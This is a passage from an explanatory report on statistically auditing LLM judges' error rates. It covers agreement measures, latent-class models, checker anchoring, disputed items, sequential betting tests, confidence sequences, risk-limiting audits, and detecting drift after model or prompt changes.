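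Low agreement is hard to interpret too, because lopsided labels lower kappa. Suppose two checkers work independently and each has both error rates from the start of this section, 3% and 10%. Their kappa will be about 0.77 if 30% of the verdicts they check are wrong, 0.60 if 7.1% are, and 0.20 if 1% are. The checkers are equally good in all three cases, so an organisation that required a kappa of at least 0.6 would tend to reject the same checkers after its judge improved.

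Comparing kappas on the same items avoids this problem. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether language models hold or abandon a position under attack, found a kappa of 0.395 between two people and kappas of 0.405 to 0.469 between people and the judge. It concludes that ambiguous items, not a failing judge, caused most of the disagreement. That is plausible, since most disputes were about partial surrenders. But the comparison used only 30 items, and a kappa from so few could easily be off by 0.3.

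### Estimating accuracy without a trusted label

*Latent-class models* are meant to estimate everyone's error rates at once, without treating any label as the truth. The true status of each item is the hidden, or latent, class. The best-known version, from Dawid and Skene (1979), usually starts by treating the majority vote as correct and calculating how often each checker departs from it. It then recalculates the likely truth, giving more weight to the checkers who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

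This can work with three checkers because they provide as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. If each checker calls a verdict right or wrong, there are eight possible patterns of answers. The frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers, since they must add up to 100%. The seven unknowns are the judge's error rate and an *f* and an *m* for each checker. Two checkers give only three numbers for five unknowns. Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two are enough if they check two groups of items with different error rates, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. Their method assumes that each checker is equally reliable in both groups.

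All of this again requires checkers to err independently, given the truth. Suppose 420 of the judge's 1,420 wrong verdicts contain mistakes so subtle that checkers fault them only 3% of the time, the same rate at which they fault right verdicts. Each checker misses 5% of the other 1,000, independently of the other checkers. A latent-class model will estimate that 5.0% of verdicts are wrong and that each checker misses 5% of them, but the true figures are 7.1% and 32%. Because the model fits the data perfectly, the checkers' answers would not reveal the problem.

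Adding several LLM judges as checkers may make this worse, because they often share mistakes, as they did with the Python comments. A small set of carefully adjudicated items is a better safeguard than more votes.

### Checkers who have seen the verdict

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If the checkers see the judge's verdict before they decide, they may accept it too readily. Suppose this makes them miss 40% of wrong verdicts instead of 10%, and reject 1% of correct ones instead of 3%. The apparent error rate then drops from 9.2% to 5.2%, and the judge looks better than it is.

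Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested 410 people to measure how seeing an LLM's suggestions affects human labels. The main task was to tag 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid-19 vaccination in New York. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. When people worked unaided, their tags had a 40% overlap with GPT-4's. In other groups, which saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the overlap was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions.

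The researchers then graded GPT-4 against both sets of human tags using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missing and extra tags. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided tags and 0.79 against the tags it had influenced. The people also agreed with each other more, with the share of suggested tags that all five chose rising from 8% to as much as 38%. An auditor might take this higher agreement as a sign of good labels.

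Labels that depend on the judge cannot serve as an independent test of it. The unaided tags were not necessarily better, though, since this task has no clear right answers and the suggestions may have helped people notice things they had overlooked. The participants were crowdworkers, who may be easier to sway than specialists, but *The LLM Effect* (2024) found a shift among expert annotators too. Their agreement with the model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they saw its suggestions.

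In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people checked figures presented as an AI's. Those who had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer than those who did not, so a checking form should take the same effort whether the checker agrees or disagrees. People with favourable views of AI missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. Because every participant saw the supposed AI figure, the experiment cannot show how well they would have done without it.

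Replacing the human checker with a second model does not solve the problem. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower scores when their prompt included information from an earlier evaluation.

A complaint probably biases a checker against the verdict, since it lists reasons why the verdict is wrong. The organisation could mix challenged and unchallenged items and have a checker label them all before seeing any verdict or complaint. The checker could then read the complaint, which may contain facts that the work doesn't, and record a second label. Comparing the two labels would show how often checkers change their label after reading a complaint.

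### Using both kinds of label

Labels from people who saw the judge's output still have some use. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models treat countries unequally when they analyse otherwise identical conflicts. An LLM judge scored each pair of responses for five kinds of inconsistency. Twenty people reviewed an earlier version's scores and agreed with 80.6% of them. The researchers recognised that seeing the scores had inflated agreement, and they used these people's labels only to calibrate the judge's prompt and choose a second judge.

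In a separate validation study, two people scored 50 pairs without seeing any judge's output. The main judge's weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.50 against these annotators, compared with 0.74 on a held-out part of the earlier labels. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.75.

Anchoring does not account for the whole drop from 0.74 to 0.50, because the researchers deliberately filled half of the blind sample with the pairs on which their two judges disagreed most. On the other half, drawn at random, the main judge's kappa was 0.69 and the annotators' was 0.81. These figures are rough, since each half had only 25 pairs. The labels that the earlier reviewers had corrected are better evidence of anchoring. The main judge, a newer version of the one they had reviewed, agreed with those corrections slightly less than the second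 judge did (0.33 against 0.38), although it had looked better on the labels as a whole.

### Verdicts on which competent people differ

Some disagreements remain even when every checker works blind and carefully. In the invented example, suppose that 2,000 of the 20,000 items are disputed. On each of these, 70% of competent checkers would give the reference label and 30% the other one. The judge's label differs from the reference label on 500 of the disputed items. It also makes 920 errors on items where competent people agree. Its error rate therefore depends on how the organisation counts the 500.

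| Rule for disputed items | Errors counted | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any departure from the reference label is an error | 1,420 of 20,000 | 7.1% |
| Either verdict is acceptable | 920 of 20,000 | 4.6% |
| Leave disputed items out | 920 of 18,000 | 5.1% |
| Count the share of checkers who would disagree | 1,720 of 20,000 | 8.6% |

The strict rule is simple and suits an organisation that has promised to apply one standard to everybody, but the reference label may depend on which checker was on duty. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, simulated ratings and found that a single rater's label led to a different decision from the whole population's on 30% of items. The simulation made disputed items very common, so the figure would usually be lower in practice.

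Accepting either verdict on a disputed item is fairer to the judge when a critic accuses it of blunders, but it also hides a consistent bias. A judge that failed every disputed item would have no errors on those items under this rule, even though about 1,400 owners might have passed with most human checkers.

The last rule in the table scores the judge against the spread of human answers. On a disputed item, the majority's label counts as 0.3 of an error and the minority's label as 0.7. No judge can reach zero under this rule, so the score needs a human baseline. Two competent checkers picked at random would differ on 42% of the disputed items, and the judge differs from a random checker on 40% of them, so on those items it can stand in for a colleague about as well as another person could. This rule seems the best choice when the judge is replacing individual human graders.

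Comparing the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another can make the judge look better than it is, especially on disputed items. Suppose an organisation counts an item as disputed when its two checkers gave it different labels. The checkers then agree with each other on none of these items, whereas a judge that picks between the same two labels, even by coin toss, agrees with one checker every time. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this effect in published studies of LLM judges for software. On the most disputed summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo's content ratings seemed to match the human consensus much better than people's ratings matched one another. When the researchers put one person in the judge's role and selected summaries by the remaining raters' disagreement, that person's lead was even larger than GPT-4-turbo's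 on the same summaries.

Comparing a judge with a pooled label can also make the judge look better than it is. On disputed explanations of why programmers had changed their code, GPT-4's agreement with the median of six raters was 0.63, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while the raters' agreement with one another was only 0.40. But a median smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to agree with than a single person. When He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five, the raters' agreement rose to 0.57, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

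Disagreement among the human raters does not explain most of the judges' failures in that study. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 also did much worse than people on summaries that all three raters had scored identically. An organisation that blames its judge's errors on ambiguity should therefore show that the errors occur mainly on ambiguous items.

Forcing people to choose one answer creates some disagreements. A person and a judge may both find an item borderline but still disagree, because the person usually passes such items and the judge usually fails them. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. In the final version of their study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse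 than judges selected with the researchers' method.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, a third box labelled "either is defensible" would collect the same information. In the simulations, one rating per item on a form like this was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a form without the extra option. The organisation could then report that 4.6% of its verdicts are clearly wrong and another 2.5% differ from the reference label on items where competent people disagree.

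## When can checking stop, and when must it start again?

The intervals so far assume that the auditor fixed the number of checks before starting. But results usually arrive one at a time, and anyone watching them will be tempted to stop when they look good.

### Stopping at a convenient moment

Suppose exactly 5% of a judge's verdicts are wrong, and the organisation wants to report that fewer than 5% are. After every random check it calculates the ordinary one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate, and it stops as soon as the limit is below 5%. It can first stop after 59 checks if none has found an error, which happens 4.8% of the time. Otherwise it can stop at 93 checks with one error, at 124 with two, and so on. The chance that it has reached a false conclusion is 7.5% by check 93 and about 12% by check 181. With an unlimited supply of verdicts, it would be certain to reach that false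 conclusion eventually.

A critic who stops when errors turn up will tend to overestimate the error rate instead. If the critic checks random verdicts from the invented organisation's log until one is wrong, and then publishes the share of wrong verdicts so far, the published figure will average about 20%, while the true rate is 7.1%. A more careful critic might wait until the lower 95% limit on the error rate rises above 5%. Even if the judge is wrong exactly 5% of the time, this happens within 40 checks in about 11% of attempts.

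An ordinary confidence interval accounts for chance error when the results are examined once, after a number of checks chosen beforehand. Someone who examines them repeatedly and chooses when to stop has many chances to get a favorable result by luck.

Deciding when to stop checking is also a problem in clinical trials. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results while the trial was running, mostly without an agreed rule for stopping. If two treatments are equally good, a single test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time. Testing twice as the data accumulate raises this to 8%, five times to 14%, ten times to 19% and a hundred times to 37%.

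Pocock's remedy was to fix the number of looks at the data in advance and require stronger evidence at each. With ten looks, each result is tested at roughly the 1% significance level. In one lymphoma trial analysed five times, the final difference was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1.58% level required for five looks, so Pocock called it "interesting but inconclusive". This approach would suit an organisation that checks its judge in monthly batches.

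### Turning one dollar into twenty

A *sequential test* lets the auditor look at the results after every check and decide whether to stop. Abraham Wald developed the classic version in the 1940s. The test is easiest to understand as a series of bets.

Suppose an auditor wants to show that an LLM judge's error rate is below 5%, and expects it to be about 2%. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar. Each clean check multiplies the money by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.032, because a clean check is slightly more likely if the error rate is 2% than if it is 5%. Each error multiplies the money by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. The auditor may stop and claim "under 5%" once the money reaches $20.

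Checking can stop after 97 checks if none of them finds an error. Each error adds about 30 checks, so an audit with one error needs 127 in total and an audit with two needs 158.

If the error rate is really 5%, the money is multiplied on average by

*0.95 × (0.98/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.02/0.05) = 0.98 + 0.02 = 1*

so the auditor has no expectation of gaining, and at any higher error rate the auditor expects to lose. If more than one auditor in 20 could turn $1 into $20, the group's average would exceed the $1 they each started with. The chance of a false claim is therefore at most 5%, however often the auditor looks. Statisticians call this *Ville's inequality*. (It treats the verdicts as an unlimited supply, which makes little difference for a few hundred checks out of 20,000.)

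The auditor can also stop early and report the current amount of money. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) points out that $16 is still reasonable evidence, since few gamblers multiply their money sixteenfold.

### What do 38 extra checks buy?

The fixed plan from the section on sample sizes needs only 59 checks, but the judge fails if it makes a single error. A judge with a true error rate of 2% would fail 70% of the time. The same judge would always pass the sequential test eventually, after about 250 checks on average. About one audit in seven would finish at check 97, and fewer than one in ten would need more than 500. A fixed plan that passed this judge 95% of the time would need about 390 checks.

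The 59-check plan is an extreme version of the same bet, in which the auditor bets that the judge never errs. Each clean check multiplies the money by 1/0.95, so it passes $20 at the 59th, but the first error reduces it to zero.

A bet on 2% tends to lose money if the true error rate is above about 3.3%. If the rate were 4%, the auditor would reach $20 only about a quarter of the time, even though the claim "under 5%" would be true. The auditor can split the dollar among several bets, such as 1%, 2% and 3%, as long as they choose them before seeing the results.

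Someone who doesn't need to stop early also loses statistical power by looking at the results continually. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated an educational trial with 200 pupils in each group. A test planned for that size detected the effect 52% of the time, while tests that allowed a look at any point detected it 17% to 21% of the time. An organisation that has a budget for exactly 400 checks and doesn't need an early answer should fix the number in advance and analyse the results once, at the end.

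### Intervals that hold at every look

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each number of checks. An ordinary interval's 95% guarantee holds only at a sample size chosen in advance, whereas with a 95% confidence sequence, every interval from the first check to the last contains the true rate in 95% of audits (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021, *RiLACS*).

To build one, the auditor bets against every possible error rate at once, and discards a rate when the bet against it reaches $20. In one simple version, the auditor spreads the bets evenly over all rates from 0% to 100%. After *n* checks with *k* errors, the interval then contains every rate *p* for which

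*C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ > 1/(20 × (n + 1))*

For 28 errors in 400 checks, the confidence sequence gives an interval of 3.3% to 12.5% for the error rate. The ordinary exact interval is 4.7% to 10.0%, and the confidence sequence would need about 1,300 checks to become as narrow.

Better bets reduce the number of labels needed, and an LLM judge can too. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, used LLM judgments both to choose which items people should label and to make the estimate more precise. On Chatbot Arena votes, they needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method. But an ordinary 95% interval of that width needs at most about 385 random labels if the auditor fixes the number in advance.

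### Audits that end in a full count

Election officials use sequential tests in *risk-limiting audits*. Suppose Alice beat Bob in the machine count. The officials draw paper ballots at random, counting a vote for Alice as 1, a vote for Bob as 0 and an invalid ballot as one half. Alice won if the average over all ballots is above one half, so the officials may stop and confirm the result once the lower end of their confidence sequence rises above one half. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count decides the election.

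With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong result has at most a 5% chance of passing the audit. The officials can also switch from sampling to a full count at any time, which never increases the risk.

The number of ballots officials must check depends mainly on the margin. If Alice really has 54% of the vote and the officials bet on that share, they will need about 950 ballots on average, whether voters cast a hundred thousand or ten million. If she has 60%, they will need about 150. Most of the checking goes to close elections and wrong results.

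Shubhanshu Shekhar and four colleagues apply the idea to company accounts in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*. Their auditor estimates what share of the total money is misstated, and stops when the confidence sequence is narrow enough, for example five percentage points wide. Large transactions are more likely to be selected, as in monetary-unit sampling. An AI system may also predict how badly each transaction is misstated, but nobody knows in advance how accurate those predictions are.

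If the auditor knows that the predictions are accurate to within a set percentage, the method can use them to choose which transactions to check. Otherwise, the auditor chooses transactions by value alone and uses the predictions to adjust the estimate, much as prediction-powered correction does. The size of the adjustment depends on how well the predictions have matched the checks so far, so useless predictions soon have almost no influence.

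Shekhar and colleagues tested this mainly on simulated accounts. In 500 trials, selection by value reached the required precision with far fewer checks than equal-chance selection, which required checking every transaction when the logical limits described earlier weren't used. Predictions within 10% of the truth reduced the number of checks further. In a set of 200 transactions, less reliable predictions also helped when they correlated strongly with the actual misstatements, but they helped less as the correlation weakened. Misstatements in real accounts may follow a less regular pattern than the simulated ones, where error rates depended only on whether a transaction was large or small.

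### What would a full count mean for an LLM judge?

For the invented organisation, a full count would require people to label all 20,000 items carefully. At five minutes each, this would take nearly 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work for one person. The human labels would then replace the judge's verdicts, so the 720 wrongly failed items would pass, but the judge would have saved no work.

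The organisation can label fewer items if it narrows its claim. A promise only about its fails requires labelling 6,000 items, which takes 500 hours.

Unlike an election authority, the organisation can also withdraw its claim. It could announce that it will check up to 600 random verdicts and publish "under 5% wrong" only if the evidence reaches 20. Because its true error rate is 7.1%, that claim would be false, and the chance of publishing it would be at most about 1 in 400. This protects readers as well as a full count would, but it leaves the owners' wrong verdicts uncorrected. An organisation that makes decisions about people should say beforehand whether it will do a full count or withdraw the claim if the evidence falls short.

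Whoever runs the audit has to store the items and verdicts before sampling starts, just as election officials have to secure the ballots before an audit. If someone can rerun the judge and replace a verdict after seeing which items are in the sample, the audit can't establish the judge's error rate.

### When does an estimate expire?

An error rate estimated from a random sample of this year's verdicts will always describe those verdicts, but it can be used for next year's only if the judge and the kind of items stay the same.

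The most obvious reason to start checking again is a new model version. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) asked different versions of the same models to review papers for a machine-learning conference, keeping the papers and prompt the same. The share of papers rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5, released seven months apart, on 183 randomly drawn papers, and by 53 points between two Gemini versions on 60 papers. No paper moved up in either comparison. Chance cannot explain the falls, because rerunning the same version on a smaller sample moved at most five papers across the acceptability threshold.

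On that smaller sample, Opus 4.6 accepted 82% of papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%, while 31% of the human reviews were favourable. Telling both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not help, and the gap between them grew from 70 to 79 points.

A newer version of a judge can be stricter or more lenient than the one before. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that all five version changes in a study of essay marking shifted the average mark, three downwards and two upwards, by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared neighbouring versions of three open models that scored research proposals. One model became more lenient. Another, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different explanation for each.

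In the three comparisons, switching to a new version replaced 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Part of this turnover is noise, since running the same version twice also changes the selection. The new versions added 12, 14 and 35 percentage points to the turnover from noise.

The organisation may not get to choose when its judge changes. Sunkavalli lost access to one model midway through the study because the provider had moved it to legacy status. Some model names also point to the provider's current version, so the organisation should use a dated version where it can and record that version with every verdict.

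Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. In Li (2026), *Who Drifted*, an instruction to reserve the top mark for flawless work lowered a judge's average scores for summaries by 10 to 23 points out of 100. A new rubric also changes which verdicts are right, so the old reference labels are no longer valid, and neither is the estimate. New items can make an estimate obsolete even if the judge stays the same, as with the batch of mostly good items in the first section.

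### Checking a new version before using it

The organisation can run a new version of the judge on items that already have reference labels, without collecting new ones. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 fixed essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift needed about 100 essays.

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new version of the judge with about 200 calls on labelled items, then responding according to the fault. If most scores have collapsed onto one value, the organisation should not use the new version. If the ranking has changed, it should rescore the old items or keep the old version. If only the average has moved, it can recalibrate. Zhang and Yang chose their thresholds after seeing much of the data, so an organisation should treat them as a starting point.

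To compare two versions of a judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts, people need to label only items on which the versions disagree. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, study how to tell whether an updated model has become more accurate, and likewise note that prompts on which both versions give the same answer need no label. Suppose the old and new judges disagree on 1,000 of the 20,000 items, so that exactly one judge is right on each of the 1,000. If people label a random 200 of these and the old judge is right on 120, the new judge has about 200 more errors in total, which raises the error rate by one percentage point. The standard error is only about 0.3 points, because the other 19,000 items cannot affect the difference.

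Zhou and colleagues label items one at a time and stop when the bets show that accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance. They warn against using Neyman allocation for this. As with active sampling, a confident mistake by the helping judge could carry enormous weight, so the auditor has to keep every bet small in case one occurs. In their tests, Neyman allocation needed more labels as the helping judge became more accurate.

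### A weekly sample with an alarm

The organisation needs to keep checking small random samples of current verdicts indefinitely, because old labelled items cannot show that new items are different. It also needs a rule for when the results should cause concern.

One such rule is a *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart, which keeps a running score. Each wrong verdict in the sample adds 9 points and each right one subtracts 1, but the score never drops below zero. The organisation investigates if the score reaches 75.

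As long as 7.1% of verdicts are wrong, the score falls by about 0.3 points per check on average and mostly stays near zero. It reaches 75 by chance about once in 12,500 checks. If the error rate doubles to 14.2%, the score rises by about 0.4 points per check and reaches 75 after about 160 checks.

| Random checks a week | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|
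| 10 | 24 years | 16 weeks |
| 50 | 5 years | 3 weeks |
| 200 | 14 months | 6 days |

Smaller changes take much longer to notice. At 50 checks a week, a rise from 7.1% to 10% would go unnoticed for about 14 weeks on average. Complaints may give an earlier warning, but not about wrong passes.

Repeating an ordinary test each week would be a mistake, for the reasons at the start of this section. In Li's simulations, an ordinary test run after every new observation raised a false alarm in 67% to 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. A method related to the CUSUM chart controlled false alarms, but on one of two datasets it detected a slight real shift towards leniency in only 8% of runs. A betting test detected the same shift in 97% of runs, so it is worth considering for an organisation that cares about slight shifts.

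An alarm does not show what has changed, so Li has the current judge keep rescoring a fixed set of human-labelled items, called *anchors*. Since the anchors never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. With 200 anchors, one rescored for every five new items, the method detected a real version change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other, typically after about 500 new items. With 50 anchors rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 7% of runs.

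If results on the anchors have not changed, the items may have changed, or the human checkers may have become stricter. The organisation can test the second possibility by slipping some old items into the checkers' work. Whatever the cause, it needs a new random sample to estimate the current error rate. It should leave out the checks that set off the alarm, because the alarm went off when errors had bunched together, and including those checks would overstate the judge's error rate.
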